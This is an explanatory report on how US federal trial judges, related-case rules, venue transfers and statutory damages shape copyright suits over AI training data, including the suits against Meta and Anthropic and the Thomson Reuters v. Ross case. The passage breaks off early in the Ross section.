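# How a few trial judges are shaping the rules for AI training data in the United States

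## How a US copyright suit gets its judge and what the ruling binds

Since 2020, authors, publishers, artists and music companies have filed more than a hundred lawsuits in US federal courts against companies that build AI systems. The main issue in most of the suits is whether a developer may copy protected works without permission to train a model. Congress has written no copyright rule for AI training. Developers rely instead on fair use, a defence that permits some unlicensed copying and that courts judge on four factors.

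The first rulings on whether AI training is fair use came from district courts, the federal trial courts, where one judge decides and the ruling binds only the parties. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb describes three of these rulings in *The Open Questions in U.S. Generative AI Copyright Litigation* (2026). In February 2025 a judge in Delaware rejected the fair use defence in a case about a legal research tool. In June 2025 two judges of the same California court accepted it for training Anthropic's and Meta's language models, though they disagreed about much of the reasoning.

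No other court has to follow any of these rulings, yet companies and lawyers act on them. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the part of its case that the judge had left for trial. In the New York litigation against OpenAI, the defendants cite both California decisions, and the Copyright Alliance (2026), a trade group for copyright owners, used a section of its October brief to argue against relying on them. The rulings' influence depends on how a suit reaches a judge, what the judge decides and how rarely a higher court can review the decision in time.

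### What a developer copies

Copyright gives an owner the exclusive right to reproduce a work, so a suit over training starts with the copies. *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 3 Generative AI Training*, published by the U.S. Copyright Office in May 2025, describes how developers make and process them. A developer first gathers material by crawling the web, buying licences or downloading collections that others have assembled. Some of those collections come from shadow libraries, websites that offer pirated books and articles. The developer then filters out duplicates and low-quality text and cleans the rest, which can include deleting menu buttons and sometimes the name of the author or copyright owner. Finally, it merges several collections into one. The Pile, a dataset used to train several language models, combines 22 smaller sets, including an archive of biomedical articles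 and a set of full-length books called Books3.

The developer then trains the model by feeding it the text in batches. Software compares the model's output with the real text and slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it produces, so that its next attempt is closer.

HHR Art Law's *Sneak Peak Copyright Office Releases Pre-Publication Version of Third Report* (2025), a law firm's summary of the Copyright Office's findings, lists the copies a developer makes when it collects works, the downloaded dataset, and the temporary copies needed to show works to the model. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, in *Copyright Office Stakes Out Position*, the Office concluded that building a dataset "clearly implicates" the reproduction right even if the developer soon deletes the copies. Few commenters to the Office disputed this for the collection stage.

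OpenAI and publishers disputed whether the finished model is itself a copy. OpenAI told the Copyright Office that weights are just "large strings of numbers" recording statistical relationships. Publishers replied with examples of models that had reproduced lyrics and articles almost word for word. The Office also cited a small test on Meta's Llama 3. Given the word "Colorless", the model put a 20% probability on "green", the second word of a famous sentence by the linguist Noam Chomsky, and then more than 90% on each word after that. The model had memorized at least that sentence. How often models memorize whole books is a question of evidence, and the answer differs from model to model.

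The Copyright Office's views do not bind judges. It issued its report on AI training only in a pre-publication version, and the Trump administration dismissed the head of the Office, Shira Perlmutter, the next day.

### The four fair-use factors

Since a developer that trains on protected books has almost certainly copied them, the fight moves to whether the copying was fair. The statute, the U.S. Code's *§ 107. Limitations on exclusive rights*, offers criticism, news reporting, teaching and research as examples of fair purposes and directs courts to consider four factors:

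1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial;
2. the nature of the copyrighted work;
3. how much of the work the user took, and how important that part was;
4. the effect of the use on the potential market for the work, or on its value.

When a newspaper critic quotes five sentences from a new novel in a review, the first fair use factor favours the critic, because the purpose is criticism, which the novel does not serve. The second favours the novel, because copyright protects highly creative work more strongly than factual work. The third favours the critic, because five sentences out of four hundred pages is very little. The fourth does too, because nobody will read the review in place of the novel. The review may still destroy the book's sales by persuading readers that it is dull, but copyright law counts the harm from offering people a substitute, not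 the harm from a bad review. If the critic posted the whole novel online under the heading "review", the first, third and fourth factors would all weigh against the critic.

AI training is harder to place because developers copy whole works, usually highly expressive ones, which appears to weigh heavily against them under the second and third factors. In practice, the third factor often follows the first, because judges have tended to ask whether the purpose justified copying whole works and how much of the protected text users can get back out of the model. The second factor rarely changes a result by itself. CALI's *Chapter 12*, part of a free casebook on copyright, teaches law students to look to the first and fourth factors.

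The main issue under the first factor is transformative use, meaning copying with a purpose or character different from the original's. It also bears on the fourth factor, since a copy that serves a different purpose is less likely to replace the original. But the two factors can favor different sides. For example, a model may learn from novels for a purpose that no novel has, and its users may then produce a great many competing novels with it. The two California judges disagree most sharply about whether those competing novels count as market harm.

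Statistical evidence better supports treating market effect as the more important of the two factors. The law professor Beebe (2020), in *An Empirical Study of U.S. Copyright Fair Use Opinions Updated, 1978-2019*, analysed 579 opinions from 435 cases and found that the fourth factor, market effect, dominates the test. The count cannot show whether judges' findings on market harm led to their conclusions on fair use or followed from them, since a judge already persuaded that a use is fair may find it easy to call the harm slight. The sample also ends before the first ruling on AI training, but it gives a fair idea of what lawyers on both sides expect to have to prove.

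### From filing to judgment

A plaintiff starts a suit by filing a complaint and has some choice of where to file. Venue rules determine which districts may hear the suit. In copyright cases, the plaintiff may sue wherever the defendant resides or "may be found", which for a large technology company usually leaves several districts open. A judge may transfer the suit to another district where the plaintiff could have brought it, after weighing the convenience of the parties and witnesses and the interests of justice. Defendants make most transfer requests.

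Within the chosen court, the clerk's office normally assigns the judge at random, but two procedures override this. Under a court's local related-case rule, a new suit goes to the judge who already has a closely connected one, so one random assignment can decide who hears many later cases. Multidistrict litigation (MDL) gathers similar suits from several districts before one judge for pretrial proceedings. A standing panel of federal judges picks that judge, and suits still unresolved when those proceedings end go back to the courts they came from.

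The defendant usually starts with a motion to dismiss, which argues that the plaintiff would have no claim even if everything in the complaint were true. Winning the motion may only delay the case. In November 2026, a California federal judge dismissed music publishers' claims over the lyrics of more than 20,000 songs but allowed the publishers to file a revised complaint, Law360 reported in *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*.

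Claims that survive a motion to dismiss go on to discovery, in which each side must hand over documents and answer questions under oath. Much of what the public knows about how developers obtained books came out this way.

In a class action, one or a few people sue for everyone in the same position. They must also ask the judge to certify the class, and if the judge does, the result binds every member who does not opt out. The judge has to find, among other things, that the members' claims have enough in common to try together. This can be difficult in copyright, where each book has its own owner, contract and registration.

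Summary judgment is a ruling without trial, which a judge gives when the facts that matter are not in dispute. All three of the first AI rulings came at this stage. Fair use trials have become less common, and Beebe found a significant shift toward summary judgment in his data. Part of the reason may be *Google v. Oracle* (2021), in which the Supreme Court treated the final question of fairness as one of law, for a judge to decide even where a jury has found the underlying facts. This helps explain why single judges, without juries, made the first AI rulings.

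If facts remain in dispute, the case goes to trial. The order of the earlier steps can vary. In the Anthropic case, the judge ruled on fair use first and certified the class soon afterwards, so Anthropic already knew which of its arguments had failed when it learned how many authors it faced.

### Appeals before the end of the case

Ordinarily, the losing side can appeal only after a final judgment, which may be years away. Congress created a narrow exception in 1958 (Harvard Law School Bankruptcy Roundtable, 2025). Under 28 U.S.C. § 1292(b), a party can bring an interlocutory appeal, one that proceeds before the case has ended in the trial court. The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia, has laid out the steps. The trial judge must first certify in writing that the order involves a controlling question of law, that there is "substantial ground for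 difference of opinion" about it, and that an immediate appeal may end the case sooner. The party then has ten days to ask the appeals court for permission, which the court may refuse.

The second condition is stricter than it sounds. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire turned down a defendant because the objection was to how the judge had applied settled law to the facts. Fair-use rulings contain many such applications. The request for an early appeal goes to the judge who made the ruling, so a judge who does not want one can find defensible grounds for refusing.

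In the Delaware case, Thomson Reuters v. Ross, both sides wanted the appeal. The judge had ruled against Ross Intelligence, a start-up that used material derived from Thomson Reuters's case summaries to train a legal search engine. In April 2025 he certified two questions, which he called "hard": whether copyright protected the summaries and whether Ross's use was fair. The Third Circuit upheld him on both in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (2026), decided on 29 September. Even this faster route took almost eighteen months from certification to decision, and during that time the trial ruling was the only one in the case that anyone could cite.

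### Which rulings bind which courts

A district court's ruling settles the dispute between the parties and sets no binding precedent. In a footnote to *Camreta v. Greene* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court quoted a standard treatise saying that such a ruling does not bind judges in other districts, other judges in the same district, or even the same judge in a later case. In *David Shelby v. M. Gelios* (2010), the Seventh Circuit wrote that a district judge's colleagues on the same court "are free to disagree with" the ruling.

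Some trial judges follow their colleagues' rulings out of courtesy, which lawyers call comity. *District Court Opinions Precedential Within the Same District?* (2010), a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, expresses surprise that a federal judge in Ohio asserted a duty to follow the court's own earlier judgments. The Ohio judge cited a 1927 New York decision, but the New York judge had spoken only of comity and had still declined to follow the earlier ruling in that case.

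The country has twelve regional appeals courts, or circuits, and a circuit's published ruling binds every district court in its region. Such a ruling can also change the behaviour of people who were not parties to the case. In the case that led to *Camreta*, the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, held that officials needed a warrant to interview suspected child-abuse victims at school. The officials won on grounds of immunity, but Oregon still revised its legal advice to child-protection workers because the next official would not have that immunity.

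A circuit's judges must follow its published rulings too, unless the full court overturns them. While the Ross appeal was pending, the Third Circuit decided another copyright case, about a website that posts technical standards. Twenty days later, in an order in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH, et al v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (2026), the court gave both sides fourteen days to explain in seven pages what the new decision meant for their case.

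The Third Circuit's Ross ruling now binds trial judges in Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania. It does not bind those in California (Ninth Circuit) or New York (Second Circuit), where the best-known suits against Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI are. Its subject also limits its reach, because Ross's tool returned passages from existing court opinions and wrote nothing new. The Third Circuit explicitly said that the case did not concern generative AI, as Law360 noted in *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Lawyers expected the ruling's reasoning to be tested in generative AI cases almost at once.

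Courts outside a circuit's region may be persuaded by its rulings but don't have to follow them, and the same is true of a trial court's rulings in every other court. This affects how lawyers argue. In the New York case, the Copyright Alliance had to address *Authors Guild v. Google*, a 2015 Second Circuit decision that allowed Google to scan millions of books for a search tool. The judge cannot reject that decision, so the Alliance argued that its facts were different and that a later Supreme Court ruling had weakened the precedents on the defendants' side. The two California rulings don't bind the judge, so the Alliance could also argue that they were wrong.

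Rulings that don't bind other judges can still persuade them, and agreement can build over time. In February 2026 the law firm Morrison Foerster saw a judicial consensus forming that training a general-purpose model is highly transformative, along with sharp disagreement on other issues. No appeals court had ruled on the question at the time, so any consensus was among trial judges.

### Statutory damages and the pressure to settle

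Companies have a further reason to act on a ruling that binds only the parties to it, because they could owe large damages if they lose a suit of their own. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights § 504* (2024), a copyright owner who registered the work in time can choose statutory damages, which require no proof of financial loss. The usual range is $750 to $30,000 for each work infringed, however many copies the infringer made. If the infringement was wilful, the maximum rises to $150,000. Sprigman (2024) notes that the award can drop to $200 if the infringer proves innocence. Within those limits, the statute requires only a sum that the court "considers just", and either side can insist that a jury choose the figure.

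For a single author with ten books, the worst case for a developer is $1.5 million, which a large company can afford to risk. A class changes the scale. Anthropic's settlement of $1.5 billion works out at about $3,000 a book, which implies roughly 500,000 books. At the maximum for wilful infringement:

500,000 works × $150,000 = $75 billion

A jury would have been unlikely to award that much, but even a one-in-fifty chance of a $75 billion verdict has an expected cost of $1.5 billion, the same as the settlement. The ordinary minimum of $750 per book would still have come to $375 million. The judge had ruled that the training itself was fair, but Anthropic still faced these potential damages because the claims left for trial concerned books it had taken from pirate sites. Once a judge has certified a class of that size, few boards would spend years waiting for a trial and an appeal to find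 out whether the judge was right.

A settlement also means that no higher court reviews the ruling. In *Camreta*, the U.S. Supreme Court repeated its earlier holding that a party that settles while its appeal is pending gives up its claim to have the adverse decision vacated. The opinion stays in the law reports, and lawyers in later cases can cite it.

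## Related-case motions and the choice of court

The blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World tracks US AI copyright suits and maps them by court and judge. It counted 65 suits on 5 December 2025 and 90 on 10 March 2026. By 31 August 2026 its map, *Copyright Suits v. AI Cos*, showed 139 suits.

The blog's total is larger than the number of separate disputes. The blog counts every case filed, including those that a judge later consolidates with others or the plaintiff drops, and lists each one under the court where it began. When authors sue several companies together and a judge splits the suit, each part can become a separate entry. The total also includes some suits against pirate libraries and a few over web scraping. Authors Alliance's *Elsevier is Suing Meta For Whom?* (2026), a commentary from a non-profit for authors who want their writing widely read, put the number of active cases in July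 at 125 or more.

Two courts have most of the suits. In the blog's December count, the Northern District of California, which covers San Francisco and Silicon Valley, had 31 of the 65 suits. The Southern District of New York, which covers Manhattan, had 21, and six other courts shared the remaining 13. The August suits, sorted by judge, were distributed similarly, with roughly half in the California court and about a quarter in the New York one. New York's actual share is larger, because the blog still lists under California several OpenAI suits that are now before a New York judge.

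In the California court, nearly every judge has had one of these suits. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *U.S. Map of Copyright Suits v. AI companies, all 81 cases*, posted in February 2026, listed only five active judges without one, and all five received one by the end of August. But the suits are spread very unevenly. On the August map, Judge Vince Chhabria had eight, all against Meta, and Judge Eumi Lee had seven, three of them by music publishers against Anthropic. In New York, Judge Sidney Stein had the suits against OpenAI and its partner Microsoft, about twenty in all. Those three judges had about a quarter of all the AI copyright suits in the country.

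Few judges have ruled on AI training. In mid-February 2026, ChatGPT Is Eating the World counted seven decisions on AI training worldwide, against 107 suits. In July, Contreras (2026), a law professor at the University of Utah, listed three American fair-use rulings, all from 2025. The judges who now have the suits will make the next rulings, and in California a local rule does much to determine who those judges are.

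### How Rule 3-12 works

The Northern District's exception to random assignment is Civil Local Rule 3-12. Under the rule, two suits are related if they concern substantially the same parties, property, transaction or event, and if it appears likely that hearing them before different judges would cause an unduly burdensome duplication of labour and expense, or conflicting results.

A party that believes a new suit may be related to an older one in the same court must promptly file a short motion in the older case, even if it doesn't want the motion granted. In February 2026, several music publishers who had sued Anthropic for a second time filed the motion and took no position on it. Concord Music Group's *Plaintiffs' Administrative Motion to Consider Whether Cases Should Be Related* (2026) reads more like an argument against relating the cases. Only eight of the nineteen publishers in the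 new suit had joined the old one, and only 145 of the new suit's 20,662 compositions appeared in the old one. Judge Lee, who had the first suit, still took the second.

The judge with the older case decides whether the new suit is related to it. If it is, the new suit moves to that judge, and the parties have to reschedule any hearings already set. If not, the judge with the next-earliest case considers the same question.

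Judges can also raise the question of whether cases are related themselves. In 2024 a suit by the writer Christopher Farnsworth against Meta went first to Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín. That October she referred it to Judge Chhabria to consider whether it was related to Kadrey v. Meta, another suit by authors, which he had been hearing since 2023 (Martínez-Olguín, 2024, *Referral for Purpose of Determining Relationship*). Chhabria ended up with Farnsworth's case as well.

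The court's one-page form for these decisions has a column for "Related" and another for "Not Related", and the judge marks one without giving reasons. Outsiders can only infer the reasons from the timing and the parties' arguments. The judge who makes the decision is also the one whose caseload depends on it.

### The suits against Meta

In June 2025 Judge Chhabria ruled in Kadrey that Meta's training was fair use, mainly because the authors who sued had offered no evidence of market dilution, the argument he found most promising. Under this theory, AI output harms authors by flooding the market with competing works, even if it copies none of theirs. He wrote that he would expect the argument to defeat the fair use defence in most cases.

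Five months later Entrepreneur Media, a publisher of business magazines and books, sued Meta and raised market dilution in its complaint. The suit went to Judge Beth Labson Freeman. Entrepreneur Media asked Judge Chhabria to take it, arguing that he already knew how Meta had downloaded and used pirated books and that a second judge would have to learn the same facts. It also had a tactical reason, since its complaint quoted his remark that a model trained on magazine articles could badly shrink the market for those articles. Meta did not oppose the request. It also stood to gain, because Judge Chhabria had ruled in its favour on training and on its alleged removal of copyright notices.

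The blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World thought the request was weak. It pointed out that most of Kadrey was already over, while Entrepreneur Media's case had not reached discovery, so any judge would have to start nearly from scratch. It was also odd for Entrepreneur Media to cite the risk of conflicting results, since it wanted a different result from the one in Kadrey. The blog also argued that a third judge's view of market dilution would help the Ninth Circuit, because Judge William Alsup had rejected the theory in Bartz v. Anthropic and Judge Chhabria had endorsed it without having to apply it.

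The blog's last argument points to a real drawback of Rule 3-12. The rule is meant to prevent disagreement between judges, but an appeals court facing a new question may learn more from several independent answers than from one judge repeating the same answer. Judge Chhabria took the suit.

In December 2025 six authors who had opted out of the Bartz settlement, including the journalist John Carreyrou, filed a single suit against eight AI companies: Anthropic, Apple, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Perplexity and xAI. In March 2026 the publisher of the *Chicken Soup for the Soul* books sued the same eight (Bloomberg Law, *‘Chicken Soup’ Publisher Adds to Copyright Suits of AI Giants*, 2026). If either suit had not been split up, one judge would have presided over claims against most of the leading developers.

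It would also have kept those claims away from the judges who already knew each company. On 25 March Anthropic (2026) told the court that it could not yet ask to have either suit related to Bartz, because that would bring seven other companies and their defences into the case. Google and Meta were holding back for the same reason, and all three needed a judge to split the suits first.

The Chicken Soup suit went to Judge Chhabria, who severed the defendants on 10 April without waiting for a motion. He called it "obvious" that they did not belong in one suit, and he kept only the claims against Meta because they appeared related to Kadrey and Entrepreneur Media. On 28 April, Judge P. Casey Pitts approved an agreement to split off the Meta claims in the Carreyrou suit, by then renamed Cambronne. Meta then asked Judge Chhabria to take those claims as well, and nobody opposed the request. In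 June a judge made the Carreyrou authors pursue six of the other companies in separate suits, according to Law360's *Anthropic, Other Tech Giants Get Authors' Copyright Suit Split*.

The outcome suited Meta, which would face one judge whose record it knew. The plaintiffs lost the advantage of a single case against the industry, but got a judge who had invited evidence of market dilution.

Having one judge hear the Meta suits has saved work. In August 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, must testify under oath, and Law360's *Zuckerberg Must Sit For Deposition In AI Copyright Suits* reported that the ruling covered four copyright cases. If each case had gone to a different judge, Meta would have had to argue the point four times, and the rulings might have differed.

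It has also given Judge Chhabria more say over the timing of an appeal. The Kadrey authors asked to appeal his fair-use ruling early, and Meta opposed the request. In July he decided to wait until he could present the issue with other cases in a "tidy package", according to Law360's *Kadrey et al v. Meta Platforms, Inc*. The other cases are presumably the related ones on his own docket. A judge with only one suit could also have refused an early appeal, but could not have chosen which cases the Ninth Circuit would see with it.

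### The suits against Anthropic

On 4 May 2026, the lawyers who brought the Chicken Soup suit sued Anthropic on behalf of Cognella, an academic publisher, over 156 works. Three days later they refiled the Chicken Soup suit against Anthropic alone. They wanted Judge Pitts, who had the Cambronne suit, to hear the Cognella case, and they filed a motion before him. Anthropic wanted Judge Martínez-Olguín, who had taken over Bartz from Judge Alsup, to hear it.

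In its motion of 8 May, Anthropic (2026) made the usual argument that keeping the cases with one judge would save work, since Judge Martínez-Olguín had spent months on the settlement and had learned the technology, the class and the economics. Both new complaints quoted the Bartz fair-use ruling, and the plaintiffs accused Anthropic of downloading books from the same shadow libraries. Anthropic also pointed to the Meta suits as evidence that judges were sending opt-out claims to the judge who had the original class action.

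Seven of the Chicken Soup works and thirteen of Cognella's were on the list of works in the Bartz settlement, and their owners had not opted them out, so the settlement probably barred new claims over them. Anthropic argued that the judge overseeing the settlement was best placed to decide what it covered.

Anthropic would naturally prefer the court that decided Bartz, which had already accepted its main defence by finding the training itself fair. The plaintiffs' lawyers had three suits against Anthropic and could hope to bring them all before Judge Pitts, who had no earlier ruling of his own to work around. But the plaintiffs also relied heavily on the part of the Bartz ruling that went against Anthropic, which concerned its library of pirated books.

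On 20 May, Martínez-Olguín (2026) marked both suits "Not Related" in *Related Case Order*. She had told Anthropic in April that she was unlikely to agree but let it file a full motion. In *Anthropic loses bid to relate Chicken Soup for the Soul, Cognella suits*, the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World noted that the Anthropic suits would now follow a different path from the Meta suits and predicted that Judge Pitts might get all three. The blog's August map groups them with his cases.

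Two judges of the same court applied the same rule to suits from the same lawyers over the same kinds of pirated books, and reached opposite answers within weeks. It may have mattered that Kadrey was still heading for trial, whereas Bartz had settled and the judge who wrote its fair-use ruling had left the case. Judge Martínez-Olguín would therefore have saved less work by taking the new suits than Judge Chhabria did.

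In August, Anthropic tried again to have a suit reassigned, this time one over song lyrics. Round Hill Music, a music publisher, sued the company on 17 August over 500 works, and the suit went to Judge Charles Breyer. On 25 August, Anthropic (2026) asked Judge Lee to take it. She already had three music publishers' suits against the company, covering 22,223 works, and had agreed to take one of them, BMG's, even though BMG was a new plaintiff. Round Hill's lawyers had also called the earlier suits related in their complaint.

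Round Hill had also sued Suno, which makes an AI music generator, and Bright Data, which sells web-scraping services. It wanted one judge to hear its two suits, so it asked Judge Breyer to relate them. If he agreed, Judge Lee would hear neither. Anthropic opposed the request and asked Judge Breyer to refer the question to Judge Lee.

Anthropic's arguments about which claims and cases belong together have shifted with its interests. In their first suit, the publishers tried to add claims that the company had downloaded pirated books through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system. Anthropic successfully objected that the new claims would "fundamentally transform" the case, so the publishers put them in a second suit in January 2026. That August, Round Hill made similar allegations about pirated books, and Anthropic cited them as one thing Round Hill's suit shared with the publishers' second suit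 and BMG's. The two positions are not strictly contradictory, since the court had kept such allegations out of the first suit, but a judge could reasonably treat claims about relatedness as advocacy.

Judge Breyer still had Round Hill's case against Anthropic when the blog drew its map, six days after Anthropic's motion. Anthropic had the stronger argument under the first part of the rule, because the case involves the same defendant, models and training data as Judge Lee's cases. Round Hill's two suits share a plaintiff and a set of songs, but their defendants built different products.

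### New York or California

Related-case rules apply only within a single court, so a plaintiff who wants to avoid a particular judge in San Francisco can try suing in Manhattan. The defendant can then ask the New York judge to transfer the suit to San Francisco. Publishers have a natural reason to sue in New York, where many of them are based, while most of the developers are in or near San Francisco.

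Huckabee v. Meta, a suit by the politician Mike Huckabee and other authors, split in 2023. The claims against Meta moved from New York to California and joined Kadrey, while those against Bloomberg, the financial news company, stayed in New York, where Judge Margaret Garnett now oversees them.

Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, failed to move its case out of Manhattan, where Dow Jones and the *New York Post* sued it in October 2024 for copying their articles. Perplexity argued that the court had no jurisdiction over it and asked, as a fallback, for a transfer to San Francisco. In *Opinion and Order* (Failla, 2025), Judge Katherine Polk Failla rejected the argument and denied the transfer. She found that most of the factors New York courts use to decide transfers were neutral. Both sides had witnesses near their preferred court, both could afford to litigate anywhere, and they would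 exchange documents electronically in either place.

The only factor favouring Perplexity was that most of the engineers who built its product worked in San Francisco. Judge Failla gave that less weight because Perplexity sold the product nationwide and because the publishers had also sued over their trademarks. She weighed it against the publishers' choice of their home court, which a judge should not disturb unless the factors strongly favour the defendant.

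In May 2026 Elsevier, Cengage, Hachette, Macmillan, McGraw Hill and the novelist Scott Turow sued Meta and Mark Zuckerberg in Manhattan. beSpacific's *Mark Zuckerberg sued for copyright infringement by Elsevier, book publishers* (2026) lists claims over torrenting, web scraping, AI training and the removal of copyright notices. Meta asked for a transfer on 26 June, and had a stronger case than Perplexity because a suit over the same downloads was already pending in California.

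Authors Alliance called the motion a minor "battle for control" and thought Meta's argument was strong. It believed the publishers had chosen New York partly for convenience and partly to raise Meta's costs. Meta preferred a court it already knew from Kadrey.

Judge P. Kevin Castel sent the suit to California on 25 September. A week later, a second group of authors, the plaintiffs in Hobbs v. Meta, stopped fighting to stay in New York. According to *Joint letter* (2026), a news item from PayAuthors, a commercial tracker of the book cases, the plaintiffs still saw strong reasons to remain but agreed to move "for reasons of efficiency". Judge Castel's order did not bind the judge in Hobbs, so they could have made him decide. They evidently thought the result was clear enough, or the cost high enough, to concede.

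The publishers then asked for their transferred suit against Meta to be assigned to Judge Chhabria, and said in their motion of 14 October that Meta agreed (PayAuthors, *Publishers ask that their transferred suit against Meta be assigned*, 2026). He found the suits related on 22 October, and PayAuthors expected the reassignment to follow under the usual rule (*Judge Chhabria rules the publishers' transferred suit against Meta is related*, 2026). Six days later he took three more suits against Meta, including Hobbs, which brought his total to at least twelve (PayAuthors, *Judge Chhabria finds the Hobbs, Older and Sheard author suits against Meta*, 2026). He has set the first Meta trial for 3 May 2027.

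The publishers had spent months trying to stay out of California, so their preference for Judge Chhabria looks surprising. They may have decided that, once in San Francisco, a judge sympathetic to the market dilution argument was the best they could get. The simpler explanation is that the rule required them to raise the matter and nobody doubted what he would decide.

Google has made the same request in Hachette v. Google, a suit that publishers and authors brought in Manhattan over the training of its Gemini models. It wants the case moved to California, where authors already have a consolidated suit against it before Judge Lee. Judge Loretta Preska heard argument on 8 October and reserved her decision, according to PayAuthors' *Judge hears argument on Google's bid to move the publishers' Gemini suit* (2026).

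### What changes when the circuit changes

A judge who receives a transferred case ordinarily applies the local circuit's reading of federal law, so the Elsevier suit's move to California put it under the Ninth Circuit's fair-use precedents instead of the Second Circuit's.

The two circuits apply the same four factors and the same Supreme Court rulings, and neither had decided a case on training generative AI when the publishers sued. Their closest precedents differ. In the Ninth Circuit's Sega v. Accolade (1992), a games company had copied whole Sega programs to learn how to make its own games run on Sega's console. The court found the copying fair because it was the only way to reach functional elements that copyright doesn't protect. AI developers similarly say that they copy entire books to learn patterns of language that nobody owns.

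Both developers and publishers can cite Second Circuit decisions in their favour. Developers can cite the Google Books ruling of 2015. Publishers can cite American Geophysical Union v. Texaco (1994), in which the court counted lost licensing fees as market harm because publishers already had a practical way to sell licences for photocopying, and Hachette v. Internet Archive (2024), in which the court rejected fair use for an online library that lent out scanned books. Publishers that sell licences to AI companies would much rather litigate in the Second Circuit, where Texaco is precedent, particularly since both California judges declined in 2025 to count lost fees for AI training as harm under the fourth factor.

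In the Perplexity case, Judge Failla wrote that both courts could decide questions of federal law equally well, so familiarity with the law was a neutral factor. The judges are equally competent, but her reasoning leaves out the possibility that they would have to follow different precedents.

On a question that no appeals court has settled, the choice of judge may matter as much as the choice of circuit. The two California judges were bound by the same Ninth Circuit decisions and still disagreed about market dilution.

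### Whether parties can steer their cases

The best-known study of how related-case rules can shape the law, law professor Katherine Macfarlane's *The Danger of Nonrandom Case Assignment* (2014), concerns policing. It examines the Southern District of New York's rule and a series of challenges to the New York police's stop-and-frisk tactics. The court randomly assigned the first challenge to Judge Shira Scheindlin in 1999. Later ones also went to her under the related-case rule, and in 2013 she ruled that the police had violated the Constitution and ordered reforms. Macfarlane argued that a rule meant for administrative convenience had given one judge near-exclusive control over an area of law for fourteen years.

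That autumn the Second Circuit took the cases away from her. It cited press interviews she had given and a hearing at which she had suggested that the plaintiffs' lawyers bring a new suit and mark it as related. The court later said it had found no misconduct. This is good evidence that lawyers can use the rule to steer a case to a particular judge, at least when that judge is willing to help. But Macfarlane studied a single line of litigation, so her article doesn't show how often this happens or whether another judge would have ruled differently.

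Defenders of the rules have a good practical argument. In its Round Hill motion, Anthropic quoted an earlier California decision that called judicial economy and the risk of inconsistent results "by far the more important" part of the test. A judge who already knows how a company collects and filters its training data has an advantage over one who doesn't. Without the rules, a developer could also receive contradictory orders about the same dataset. In the AI cases, this argument is strongest for discovery, where the questions repeat from suit to suit, and weakest for fair use, where nobody yet knows the right answer.

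The AI suits support a limited version of Macfarlane's concern. Courts still assigned each company's first judge at random, and neither side could have known in 2023 that Judge Chhabria would become interested in market dilution. But later plaintiffs could read his opinion before deciding where to sue and what to plead, as Entrepreneur Media openly did.

Judges sometimes refuse to treat cases as related, as Judge Martínez-Olguín did when Anthropic asked. In New York, a plaintiff can state that a new suit is related to an older one. Encyclopaedia Britannica named the Dow Jones case when it sued Perplexity, but in September 2025 Judge Failla declined to treat the suits as related, although the defendant and the technology were the same. The blog's August map shows Britannica's suit with Judge Jennifer Rochon and a later one by CNN with Judge Preska, so several judges may rule independently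 on the same Perplexity product.

The choice of judge got less scrutiny in the suits against Meta. The plaintiffs and Meta either agreed to the motions that brought Entrepreneur Media, Chicken Soup, Cambronne and Elsevier to Judge Chhabria or did not object, so nobody in court argued that another judge should hear the cases.

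## Thomson Reuters v. Ross: a trial ruling upheld on appeal

Thomson Reuters v. Ross is the only one of the three fair-use rulings issued by trial judges in 2025 that has been through an appeal. The dispute was over a search engine for lawyers and began in 2020, before ChatGPT existed.

### How Ross trained its search engine

Nobody owns the text of American court opinions, but there are millions of them, and lawyers pay for help finding the ones they need. Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal research service, provides this help partly through headnotes, which are short summaries of individual points of law in an opinion. Each headnote appears above the opinion and links to the passage it summarises. According to the Third Circuit, Thomson Reuters tells its editors to keep headnotes within 800 characters where possible, to generally follow the court's own language, and to make sure each headnote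 makes sense to someone who hasn't read the opinion.

Ross grew out of an IBM competition that three computer science students at the University of Toronto had entered. They wanted lawyers to type a question in ordinary English and get back the passages that answered it. Ross had about ten million opinions to search, but it needed examples to teach a program which passages answer which questions. Westlaw refused to license its content to Ross, according to the ABA Journal.

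Ross hired LegalEase Solutions, a legal research company, to write the examples. LegalEase and a subcontractor wrote about 25,000 memos, each built around one legal question. The writer put four to six extracts from court opinions under the question and labelled each one great, good, topical or irrelevant. Ross converted the memos into a form a computer could read and used them to train its program to recognise passages that respond well to a question.

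The writers needed many questions, and they found headnotes "an easy way" to frame them. Suppose a headnote says that a landlord may not keep a deposit to cover ordinary wear. The writer turns it into a question, "May a landlord keep a deposit to cover ordinary wear?", and then needs a passage that answers it, which Westlaw has already linked to the headnote. The passages that writers labelled "great" were most often the ones Westlaw had linked, so the memos drew on both the editors' wording and their matching of points to passages.

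LegalEase's lawyers had instructions to do more than copy and paste, as Virginia Lawyers Weekly (2025) reported, but many did little more. Ross's own expert identified 2,830 headnotes that the memo questions closely resembled, although the questions differed significantly from the text of the opinions. Those headnotes became the centre of the case.

Ross's engine answered users with passages from public court opinions. It never showed them headnotes or wrote text of its own. But Ross competed openly with Westlaw. Its advertisements compared the two services, its executives hoped to replace Westlaw, and some law firms switched to Ross. Thomson Reuters sued in 2020. Ross shut down its platform the following year and blamed the cost of the litigation, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026). The article is a reprint of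 a report by Reuters, which Thomson Reuters owns.

### Judge Bibas's two rulings

Judge Stephanos Bibas normally sits on the Third Circuit. He heard the Ross case in Delaware under a federal law that lets a circuit's chief judge temporarily assign an appeals judge to a trial court in the region. His rulings there had no more legal force than any other trial judge's, and his Third Circuit colleagues would hear any appeal.

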